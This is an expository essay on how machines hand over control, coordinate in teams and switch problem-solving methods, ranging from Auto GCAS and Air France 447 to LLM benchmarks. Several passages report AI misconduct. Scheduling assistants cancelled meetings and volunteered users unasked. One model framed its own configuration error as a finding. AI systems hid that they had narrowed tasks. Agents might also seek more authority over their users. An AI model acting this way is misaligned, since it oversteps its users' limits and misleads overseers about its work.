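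The designers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put the system's main purpose last because pilots may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and then it can't prevent any collisions. The fifteen test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it didn't give false alarms. They also liked the two arrows on the cockpit display that move toward each other as a takeover approaches. The Boeing 737 MAX had no such cue for the software that pushed its nose down. The arrows also create a risk, since a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before.

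During a recovery, pilot and software share control unevenly. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog on a test programme in which a pilot overrode the software for 0.3 seconds and the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height as a result. The designers responded by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw, but the pilot can still pull the nose up harder or disengage the system with a switch on the stick. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two incidents over a Nevada range, pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

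The Air Force laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, gives the figures as 12 and 13. Neither source counts the crashes that the software failed to prevent, so the figures don't show a success rate. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but Lyons and colleagues describe that number as a design target based on past accidents. In testing that ended in 2010, the software made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

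Auto GCAS has an operating envelope too. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 without the system disappeared at night. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a mission computer fault had left the pilot unable to see his flight path or altitude. The loss brought calls to install Auto GCAS sooner. But a former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS uses data from the same computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. A single fault could therefore leave the pilot unable to cope and also disable the machine meant to take over from him.

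How the system hands back control is also a design choice. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, consider a version for light aircraft and list several ways to end a recovery. The autopilot can keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, return control at once, or go back to whatever state it was in before the danger. An unconscious pilot is clearly better off with the first option, while one who was only distracted might prefer the second, but the software may not be able to distinguish between these cases.

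### When to ask, and how long to wait

Auto GCAS makes one kind of decision, so its designers could set the rule in advance. Machines that make many kinds of decisions need a more general way to choose between acting and asking. Adjustable autonomy is a machine's ability to vary how much it decides for itself, by passing decisions to a person or another machine and taking them back if necessary.

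Suppose a machine acting alone succeeds 90% of the time. A person would succeed 98% of the time, but each second of waiting costs one point. If the answer arrives after t seconds, asking is better only when

98 − t > 90, that is, when t < 8.

A person who answers in 3 seconds improves the result by 5 points, but one who reaches an equally good decision in 12 seconds makes it 4 points worse.

A machine that hands a decision to a person can rarely predict how long the answer will take. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe learned this from software assistants they built for their own research group, described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each assistant, called Friday, rescheduled its user's meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. The first version learned from examples when to hand a decision to the user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply,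 leaving colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone, but this caused new problems. When the time ran out on one decision, an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It correctly applied a rule it had learned but didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

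Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between acting and asking with a planned sequence, such as "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide alone". The value of asking, waiting until time T and then acting alone is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the person's and the machine's decisions, and W is the loss from waiting. The first part of the formula covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where none does.

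In the earlier example, suppose a person at their desk always answers after 4 seconds and a person who is away never answers. If q is the probability that they are at their desk, asking and giving up after 4 seconds is worth

94q + 86(1 − q) = 86 + 8q.

This beats acting alone only if q is above 0.5. After 4 seconds of silence, the machine can be sure that nobody is there, so it only loses by waiting longer. The odds get worse if the same person is answering many machines at once.

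A sequence can also include a step that delays the deadline, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. This helps because waiting does little harm before a meeting, but the harm grows quickly once people are sitting in the room. Postponing would not help in the one-point-a-second example, because each second of waiting loses the same number of points wherever the deadline falls. Planning ahead also solves the problem of the 50 postponements, because the software can compare one long delay with a series of short ones.

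The new assistants ran for months in their developers' own office and made thousands of these choices. Scerri and colleagues judged the choices consistently sensible, but they were evaluating their own system, and the stakes were low: a mistake might make someone miss lunch. Even there, users wanted a way to forbid particular actions, and the researchers added one.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using the same approach to govern when today's software agents act, ask for information, seek permission or hand back control. The calculation would need to include whether an action can be undone. An agent might be as likely to delete a database by mistake as to order the wrong lunch, but the lunch order is much easier for the user to correct.

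### Working with a stranger

Friday worked with a familiar user and followed rules that the whole group shared. In ad hoc teamwork, a problem that Peter Stone and colleagues set out in 2010, a machine has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without any prior agreement on how to work together. A rescue robot would face this problem if it arrived at a collapsed building that another country's robots were already searching.

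One approach gives the machine a list of teammate types and a probability for each, which it updates as it watches. Suppose the rescue robot's list has two types. A sweeper usually enters the nearest unsearched room, with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays near its partner. A follower does the reverse, entering the room with probability 0.2. The robot starts with even odds and sees the stranger enter the room:

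P(sweeper) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

If the stranger does it again, the calculation starts from 0.80 and gives

P(sweeper) = (0.8 × 0.80) / (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.94.

After two observations the robot can reasonably start at the other end of the building and leave the nearby rooms to its partner.

The method's weakness is that it only compares the listed types with each other. Suppose the stranger is carrying casualties outside, which neither type describes, and does something that a sweeper would do 4% of the time and a follower 1%. The ratio is still four to one, so the robot's belief again rises to 0.80 after one such action and 0.94 after a second, although both types predicted the behaviour badly. Random behaviour can also mislead the robot. If the stranger is equally likely to enter the room or stay put each time, then after 20 observations there is an 82%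 chance that the robot is at least 94% sure of one type or the other.

A partial fix is to add a third type, "neither", which starts with a probability of 10% and assigns equal probability to each of ten possible actions. The other two types split the remaining 90% evenly. After two of those odd actions, "neither" is the most probable type, at 57%. The robot now has evidence that it doesn't understand its partner, but it still has to work out how to help.

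Instead of writing a list, many researchers train the machine with a large, varied population of simulated partners. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), such methods often adapt little to partners outside that population, so it limits the machine much as a written list would. A machine can also have trouble observing what its teammates do. *RecBayes* (2025) presents a method that never needs to observe their actions directly, even in training.

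Adapting to unfamiliar partners seems to help when those partners are people. In a study with 119 participants, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) found that teams with an adaptive agent scored higher than teams with either of two comparison agents (p = .003). Participants also rated the adaptive agent as smoother to work with and more trustworthy than one of the comparison agents.

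### Two halves of a maze

Language models can talk to an unfamiliar partner, which ought to make cooperation easier. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with 32 models and a six-by-six maze. Two models each received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move, with up to 50 turns of conversation and no prescribed message format.

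Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps. The second solo test separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, including some that were almost perfect alone.

Many failures happened because the partners never agreed on what their words meant. In one conversation, a model gave positions as row then column without saying so, and its partner read them as column then row. The start and finish were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake at first.

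Who spoke first made a large difference. OpenAI's o3, paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when the weaker model did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style, even though it could have vetoed any bad move. Results improved substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and a second copy of the weaker model then replaced it, because that message had set the coordinates and the starting point. Bringing o3 in late to help two weak models worked less well the longer they had been talking.

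These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. The effect of speaking order is still a useful warning to designers, because a capable machine that joins a team in a junior role may take on the team's bad habits.

### Teams that choose their own leader

A group of agents can assign roles before starting a task or change them along the way. The robots in *DynaHMRC* (2026) do both. They first exchange plans and campaign speeches and elect a leader for the whole task. In later discussions, they can change who does what under that leader.

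Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared eight ways of coordinating teams of 4 to 256 language-model agents on 25,000 tasks. The best method fixed the order in which agents took turns but let each choose its own role. It did 14% better than central control and 44% better than leaving everything to the agents. Models below a certain level of ability did better with a rigid structure, so freedom to choose a role apparently helps only agents that can choose well. Even strong agents benefited from having the order set for them.

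Recognising the best member is a separate difficulty. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of agents exercises from human psychology, such as ranking the equipment that astronauts stranded on the Moon would need. The teams consistently did worse than their best member working alone, even when told who the expert was.

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, got a more encouraging result by moving authority as well as information. Each team had a chair, an agent that received the task, called on the other agents and submitted the final answer. Between rounds, the agents revised their own instructions or memories, and the team could add or drop roles. In one of the four arrangements, called competition, the role of chair passed to the agent with the single highest score in the last round.

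The most successful teams scored up to 25 points higher than a strong agent that had improved itself alone. They did this by putting their most capable member in charge while most of the others stepped back. No single arrangement was best for every team, and self-improvement without any social structure rarely helped.

The 25-point gain calls for some caution because it is the largest among 108 combinations of team, structure, learning method and test, and the best of so many results will partly reflect luck. Hwang and colleagues also report that running the same team again changed the outcome on about a third of the validation problems. They found more simply that the assignment of roles can matter a lot. On a web-research test, before any self-improvement, a team scored 48.3 when the strong model was given to the agent that searched the web, and at most 28.3 when it was given to a different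 agent. Adding more strong agents to the first team raised its score only to about 52.

Together the two studies suggest that telling a team who its expert is may not be enough, and that the team has to give the expert the final say. But the studies used different tasks and models, so a direct test would have to keep the teams and the expert the same and vary whether the expert has the power to decide.

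### Air France 447

Auto GCAS returns control when the aircraft is upright and climbing. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected at a much worse moment, at night over the Atlantic, after ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the speed readings stopped agreeing. The Airbus A330, bound from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, could still fly, but the surprised crew pulled its nose up until the wings stalled, and did not recover before it hit the sea. All 228 people on board died.

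AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* covers a two-part study of this accident and the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo the same year. Eric Geiselman, the lead author, compared the sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up their hands and blurting "Your plane!" to the co-pilot. The study recommended warning the crew before the autopilot disconnects. The rules at the time required a warning only afterwards.

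An early warning works well if the autopilot is drifting slowly towards a limit. It is harder to provide when the sensors fail within seconds, as they did on flight 447. In that case the autopilot might do better to hold a steady nose angle and engine power, giving the crew time to catch up. Pilots learn to do the same when they lose their airspeed readings.

They need that time because someone who has been watching a machine work often knows less about the situation than someone who has been doing the job. Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next, and an alarm provides only the first. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions with the help of an automated adviser, which then failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation were slower to decide after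 the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this poorer grasp was the shift from working out decisions to passively following them.

This changes the arithmetic of asking for help. The person in the earlier example succeeded 98% of the time, but only because they already understood the problem. Suppose instead that they have been out of the loop, would succeed only 60% of the time if they had to act at once, and gain 5 points for each second they spend catching up, to a maximum of 98. Waiting still costs 1 point a second. Until they reach the maximum, a decision after t seconds is worth

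60 + 5t − t = 60 + 4t,

which passes the machine's 90 only after 7.5 seconds. By 8 seconds, the cost of waiting has used up the advantage. The person is the better decision-maker for half a second, and a machine that hands over and demands an immediate answer has exchanged a 90% chance of success for a 60% one.

On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot had no reliable airspeed reading, so it could not continue as before. When a machine has to hand over control like this, a designer can still help the person perform better from the start by keeping them involved beforehand.

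### What negotiating a role requires

*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) defines a role as a function, a responsibility and a set of actions, including whether to behave as a leader, a follower or an assistant. A machine that switches modes changes its actions but keeps its responsibility unless someone else takes it up.

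Human pilots confirm a handover by talking. One says "You have control" and keeps flying until the other answers "I have control". A machine that hands over by sending a message may get no such answer. Scerri and colleagues give the example of an email, after which the software may be unable to determine whether the user has read it, so for a while nobody is making the decision. The opposite danger is two leaders giving conflicting orders. The robots in *DynaHMRC* avoid this by announcing one leader to everyone before they start, but they keep that leader even if the task changes.

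The other party also has to be willing. When Scerri's group needed a speaker, the assistants bid for the slot on behalf of their users, and one bid recorded that its user was able to give the talk but didn't want to. A machine that modelled only its partner's skill would have booked that user, so it also needs to estimate workload and willingness. Meanwhile, the partner is forming a view of the machine. Zacharias and colleagues illustrate this as an infinite regress, in which each teammate's model of the other contains a model of itself. Asking a direct question often takes less effort than adding another layer of modelling, if there is time to ask.

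Auto GCAS does not negotiate its role in flight. Test pilots and engineers worked that out years earlier, when the pilots flew at the ground to show how late the system had to take over for them to accept it. The Air Force's table lists the system as having peer flexibility, but it only makes a well-chosen switch between two roles that people prepared in advance. That is probably the right design for a decision that has to be made in under two seconds. It would not help a machine whose partner proposed a role that nobody had prepared.

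Research on teams of people and machines often leaves out role changes. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) identifies a group of 11 studies, a fifth of those it classified, in which at least three people and machines work closely together. Ten of the 11 teams formed for a single task and then disbanded, and their members' roles were typically not interchangeable. Such studies can show how well a team performs with fixed roles, but little about how it would renegotiate those roles partway through a task.

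People and machines don't negotiate as equals, either. An agent can learn how its behaviour affects what its user will delegate next, and could use that to gain more authority. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* argues that gaining autonomy must not replace respect for the limits the user has chosen. Even if a machine needs permission to take control, Flight 447 is a reason to be wary of letting it give up control freely, because a person can be as unprepared to receive control as to lose it. An unconscious pilot can't give permission, so any agreement to let the software take over has to come before take-off.

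## How a machine changes its way of solving a problem

A machine may need to change how it does a task even when the task and its role stay the same. A delivery robot in a hospital might normally look up a stored route to each ward. If builders close a corridor, it can search the floor plan for a new one, which takes longer but doesn't rely on the stored route. The machine needs some rule for deciding when to switch methods.

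### Matching the method to the problem

John Rice gave this decision its standard form in 1976 and called it the algorithm selection problem. An algorithm is a step-by-step method, and Rice's model connects four things:

1. a problem x, such as finding a route to ward 6;
2. its features f(x), which are quick measurements such as the number of junctions and how many have a barrier across them;
3. a selection rule S, which takes the features and picks a method A from those available;
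4. the performance p(A, x), meaning how well that method does on that problem.

To train the rule, engineers run every method on many sample problems and record the features and the results. They then look for the rule with the best average performance,

S* = argmax E[p(S(f(x)), x)]

where E averages over the problems they expect the machine to meet.

Choosing well among existing methods can improve results more than developing a better one. In the 2014 SAT Competition, 35 programs tested whether long logical formulas could be made true. The best program, Lingeling, solved 77% of the 300 formulas in one track. Using the best of the 35 for each formula would have solved 92%, or about 45 more. A real selector would solve fewer because it has to choose before the results are known.

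The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012) suggests that a selection rule that generalises well may be preferable to the one that performs best, and cites researchers who accepted a slightly weaker rule because people could understand it. Understandability matters when people work in a team with the machine. Zacharias and colleagues warn that people may distrust a machine that tackles a problem in an unfamiliar way, because they suspect that the approach is faulty or unchecked. A machine that often changes its method gives them more occasions to suspect this.

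### The price of further thought

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computation as an action with its own benefit and cost. Deciding how much to compute is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. In a simple form, the value of a further computation c is

V(c) = E[U(action chosen after c) − U(action chosen now)] − cost(c)

where U measures how much good an action does. More computation pays only if it might change what the machine does. If the hospital robot estimates 4 minutes for one route and 10 for the other, refining each estimate by a minute can't alter the choice, so the refinement wastes time.

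Working out V also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. Russell and Wefald end this regress by assuming that the machine will act right after the next computation. This assumption can make a machine stop computing too early when two computations together would change its choice but neither would alone.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two complete methods. Suppose a fast method is right 70% of the time and takes 1 second, while a slow one is right 90% of the time and takes 20 seconds. A right answer is worth 100 points, a wrong one nothing, and each second costs c points. The slow method is better when

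90 − 20c > 70 − c, that is, when c < 20/19, or about 1.05.

If each second takes half a point off the score, the slow method scores 80 and the fast one 69.5. If each second takes off 2 points, the slow method scores 50 and the fast one 68. A robot that plans overnight should therefore use the slow method, but the same robot may do better with the fast one when a patient is waiting.

### Out-of-date records

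Suppose conditions change and the slow method is right only 60% of the time, while the fast method is still right 70% of the time. The slow method is now worse even without a penalty for time. With the penalty still at half a point per second, it is worth 50 points, 19.5 fewer than the fast one.

A selector trained on the old results still scores the slow method at 80 and keeps choosing it. If engineers froze the selector after training, it will never correct the mistake. Better arithmetic will not help, because the formula is right but its 90% figure is out of date. The selector cannot distinguish the new problems from the old ones unless one of the features reflects the change.

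A selector that keeps learning can recover, but perhaps slowly. Suppose it averages all its past results for the slow method, starting with 1,000 results that average 90%. It should switch once that average drops below 79.5%. If new results hold steady at 60%, that takes 539 more problems and loses over 10,000 points.

If the selector averages only the latest 50 results, it switches earlier, at about the eighteenth problem, but the average is noisier. Even if nothing has changed, a method that is right 90% of the time will get 39 or fewer right in about 1% of runs of 50, a score low enough to make the selector abandon it by mistake.

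After abandoning the slow method, the selector collects no more results for it, so it can't detect that the method has recovered or was never at fault. The usual remedy is to try the rejected method occasionally. This keeps the machine flexible, but using the rejected method on one problem in 20 loses about a point per problem while the current method is still better.

### Impasses in Soar

The selector chooses by predicting performance. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, changes method when it runs out of knowledge. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed program structure meant to support everything an agent does, from moving to planning. Its rules propose possible actions and express preferences among them, and the program then selects one action and applies it. When this cycle can't continue, Soar has reached an impasse. There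 are four main kinds:

- no rule proposes an action;
- the rules propose several actions but give no reason to prefer one;
- the preferences contradict each other;
- the program has selected an action but has no rule for carrying it out.

Suppose the hospital robot runs on Soar and must choose between two open corridors, with no rule favouring either. Soar sets up a smaller problem whose only goal is to break the tie. To solve it, the program can use quite different methods from the ones that failed to settle the choice, such as simulating both journeys, recalling last week's journeys or asking a porter. When one of these methods gives an answer, Soar resumes the original problem.

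Soar can then learn from the episode through chunking. It traces which facts led to the answer and compiles them into a new rule, such as "if the destination is ward 6 and both corridors are open, take the north one". The next time the robot is in that situation, it goes north without an impasse.

The new rule saves time but removes an occasion to reconsider the choice. If the rule's conditions don't include the state of the floor, it still applies after a leak makes the north corridor slippery. Because the rule supplies an answer, Soar reaches no impasse and doesn't try another method. Impasses work well when knowledge is missing, but they don't catch a rule that gives a wrong answer. That takes other rules that compare the actual result with the expected one, much as goal reasoning does.

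Chunking also shows how the two halves of cognitive flexibility differ. When the robot breaks the tie by simulation, it changes its method for the short term, using abilities it already has, whereas compiling the answer into a rule is long-term learning that changes what it can do next time. Zacharias and colleagues put both under one heading, but a machine can have either without the other. A route planner may switch among five built-in methods without ever learning a new one. A neural network that engineers retrain every month may acquire new methods regularly but have only one way of working between retrainings.

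A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so within a conversation it can change its method only through the text in its context. A method it works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless someone saves it in a file or uses it in later training.

### Fast and slow together

Many designs combine a quick, habitual process with a slower, deliberate one. Psychologists had described human thought in these terms for decades before Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in 2011. Engineers use the two processes together in two ways that affect flexibility differently.

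In the first, both processes run all the time on different parts of the job. In the robots with a planner and a movement policy, the planner chooses the next step while the policy moves the arm. This division of labour is fixed, so the machine doesn't need to change method.

In the second, the fast process goes first and the slow one takes over if the fast one is unsure. This can beat either method alone. Take the earlier example again, at half a point a second, and suppose that the fast method's 70% is an average of 95% on easy problems and 45% on hard ones, in equal numbers. Suppose also that it can tell which is which, and that the slow method is right 90% of the time on both. The machine tries the fast method on everything and adds the slow one only for the hard half:

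- easy problems: 95 − 0.5 = 94.5 points;
- hard problems: 90 − 10.5 = 79.5 points.

The average is 87, compared with 80 for always using the slow method and 69.5 for always using the fast one.

Combining the two methods also limits the damage when conditions change. If the slow method falls to 60%, the average drops to 72%, while a machine that always used the slow method would drop to 50%. But this protection depends on the fast method having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the change causes it to make errors on easy problems without lowering its confidence, the machine won't use the slow method to correct them.

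### Reasoning effort and routing

Most leading language models generate reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons first, and users can't switch this off. The model varies the amount of reasoning to suit the request, and its default effort setting is "high".

Further thought can take a lot of time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in trials by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and took more than four minutes to produce its first word. That may be worthwhile for checking a proof overnight, but it is too slow for a conversation or for a robot about to drop a tray. O'Shei concludes that engineers still have to route tasks so that such models run only when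 faster and cheaper ones get stuck.

Often a person chooses which model handles a task. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends its Opus 5.5 model at medium effort for most tasks, two smaller models for routine work, and Fable 5.2 for harder problems. The user is then doing algorithm selection, based only on a guess at the task's difficulty.

Software can also choose the method. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each question either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasoned first. The router broke down for part of launch day, and ChatGPT seemed much less capable until the company fixed the router. The models had not changed, so users can mistake a faulty selector for a problem with the methods it chooses between.

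Another approach is to wait for a failure. One user quoted by thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives each problem to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and turns to the larger Astra only if Sol fails. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives figures that show why this makes sense. On a coding test, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If Sol costs 1 unit, Astra costs 5, and Sol solves a share s of the problems, trying Sol first costs

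1 + 5(1 − s),

which is less than 5 whenever s is above 0.2. So Sol needs to solve only a little over a fifth of the problems for the approach to save money. The calculation assumes that the user can recognise a failure at no cost. That is reasonable for code with automatic tests, but much less so for legal advice.

### Sorting cards by a changing rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard psychological test of whether people drop a rule that has stopped working. A player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and hears only whether each match was right. Once the player has matched by colour for a while, the examiner changes the rule to shape without saying so. A flexible player notices the run of errors and tries something else, while a rigid one keeps matching by colour.

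de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a text version to six open language models. Each game had 102 cards, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 cards. The instructions warned that it would. The models were right on 27% to 44% of cards, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. On another 31% to 50% of cards, they followed the previous rule.

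These scores are poor even compared with guessing, since a player who picked one of the three rules at random for each card would be right about a third of the time. The models also failed to improve with more exposure to a new rule, whereas people typically need about two cards to find it. The models' accuracy fell as the game went on, so the growing record of feedback apparently did not help them.

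de Langis and colleagues deliberately left out models that reason step by step, because the tests they adapted push people to answer quickly. Later results were much better. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported what its title announces, and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the best of ten newer models within or above the human range on text cards.

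In the version of the card-sorting test used by Haznitrama and colleagues, the rule changes after five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of cards used. A player who makes two mistakes before getting five right scores 5/7, or 0.71. Eleven people averaged 0.78 without a record of their earlier moves and 0.84 when they could see one, as the models could. Of the three abilities tested, the models did best on card sorting.

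Weaker models still had trouble when they saw pictures of the cards instead of descriptions. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out. Going back to a rejected rule is the familiar kind of rigidity, but drifting is almost the opposite, since the model abandons a method that is working. A machine that changed method more readily would go back to rejected rules less often but would probably drift more.

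The studies suggest that reasoning models can drop a failing rule. They don't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning, because the models were also newer and the tests differed. Card sorting is also an easy test, because there are only three or four rules to choose from and the examiner announces every error immediately. The hospital robot may have to detect without being told that its route has failed, and it may have no stored method that works.

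### Habits that look like solutions

A habit is harder to drop when nothing says it is wrong. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, the way to get 100 is to fill the second jar, pour off the first once and the third twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

Luchins gave people several water-jar problems with the same solution, then asked them to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The method they had practised works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people still used the practised method. When the jars held 28, 76 and 3 and the target was 25, that method gave 42, and the only sensible answer was 28 − 3. Many of them failed to find it, although the problem is easy for someone who has not practised the method.

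Haznitrama and colleagues saw something similar in models solving pattern puzzles, where the task is to fill in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. Some models passed over a simple rule, such as joining two strings of letters, and looked for elaborate ones such as "symmetry grids". Unlike Luchins, the researchers didn't teach the models a habit first, so it is only a guess that the elaborate ideas came from habits formed in training.

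Open-ended work gives a machine even fewer signals. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models in October met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs it was supervising couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

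This is a more serious error than keeping to the wrong card rule. Astra treated evidence that its method had failed as evidence about the subject. The failures were easy to see, and a person might have raised the limit and run the experiment again. In Soar's terms, Astra never reached an impasse, because it had an explanation for every result.

A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to this kind of work.

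A model may rely on its first attempt because it undervalues further computation or can't think of another approach. It may also have learned in training to finish promptly, or it may judge its first attempt too favorably to see any reason for a second. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which supports the last explanation. A direct test would be to tell the model that its first attempt had failed, without saying why, and see whether its second attempt used a different approach or just tidied up the first.

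Some machines respond to difficulty by changing the problem. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems tackled 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. In 21 cases, the system had narrowed the task without reporting it. Narrowing can be sensible if the machine reports it, but here it hid that the original method had failed.

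### More reasoning or different reasoning

Whether a higher effort setting changes a language model's method depends on the level of description, as with the braking car. The model produces each word by running the same network with the same weights, and a longer answer takes more runs. But the text can contain real changes of approach. For example, a model might try algebra for a page, then switch to testing small cases with a short program because the equations are getting messier.

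At the level of the text, results can help to tell the two apart. Suppose a method can solve 60% of a set of problems, with an even chance of success on each attempt, and can never solve the other 40%. If the machine can recognise a right answer, its success rises with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 8 | 59.8% |

Suppose a machine's first method can solve 60% of a set of problems, with an even chance of solving each of them per attempt. More attempts with that method will never take the machine past 60%. If it switches after four attempts to a second method, which has an even chance per attempt on only half of the problems the first can't solve, four attempts with each method will solve 75% on average. Success that levels off with more attempts therefore suggests that the machine is repeating one method, while success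 on new kinds of problem suggests that it has changed methods. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a plateau may also mean that the remaining problems are too hard for any method the machine could try.

The available results look more like a plateau. thezvi gives Fable 5.2 a score of 62 on Artificial Analysis's index at the "xhigh" setting. O'Shei puts the model's leading score at 65, which thezvi attributes to the maximum setting. In the Carnegie Mellon test, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while the leader, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 1.3 hours. That comparison is weak evidence, because a poor model may take longer and still do badly. Showing whether the extra hours helped would require testing the same model at several time limits.

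Extra reasoning can even do harm. Haznitrama and colleagues switched it off in the models that allowed this and found that those models did better on text puzzles with eight answers to choose from. They think that reasoning at length gave the models more chance to be misled by the wrong options. The effect was mixed on puzzles that required a written answer and on puzzles with pictures. So whether to reason at length is a choice of method, and the best choice depends on something as minor as the answer format.

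The software around a model may matter more than the effort setting. thezvi quotes results for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% for $24,200 with the standard software that connects models to the games. With a different version, called a "provider adapter", it scored 100% for $4,100. Sol, with the same adapter and less reasoning, scored 98.2% for $1,500. The adapter changed how Astra worked on the games, but people made that change, not the model itself.

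## Why performance collapses outside the foreseen conditions

A machine can change its task, role or method only in response to its sensor readings and how its software interprets them. If either is wrong, the machine may act sensibly for a situation that doesn't exist. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of literal-minded machines, which act on a model of the world but cannot tell whether it matches the world they are in. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) connects Wiener's warning to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

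### The software in the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to lower the nose if the aircraft pitched up too far. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two vanes measured this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. It acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and that vane gave a high reading.

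Pilots also move the stabiliser with an electric switch on the control column. They call this trimming, and it saves them from pulling or pushing on the column continuously. Trimming interrupted MCAS but also reset it, so it could act again five seconds later.

Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6° per activation. Flight tests at low speed led the company to raise the limit to 2.5°, out of a possible 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Suppose a pilot answers each activation with 1.5° of nose-up trim. That would have undone every activation under the old limit, but under the new one the stabiliser is still 1° out of place after the first cycle and 2° after the second, and the third activation pushes it to the stop.

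### Lion Air 610

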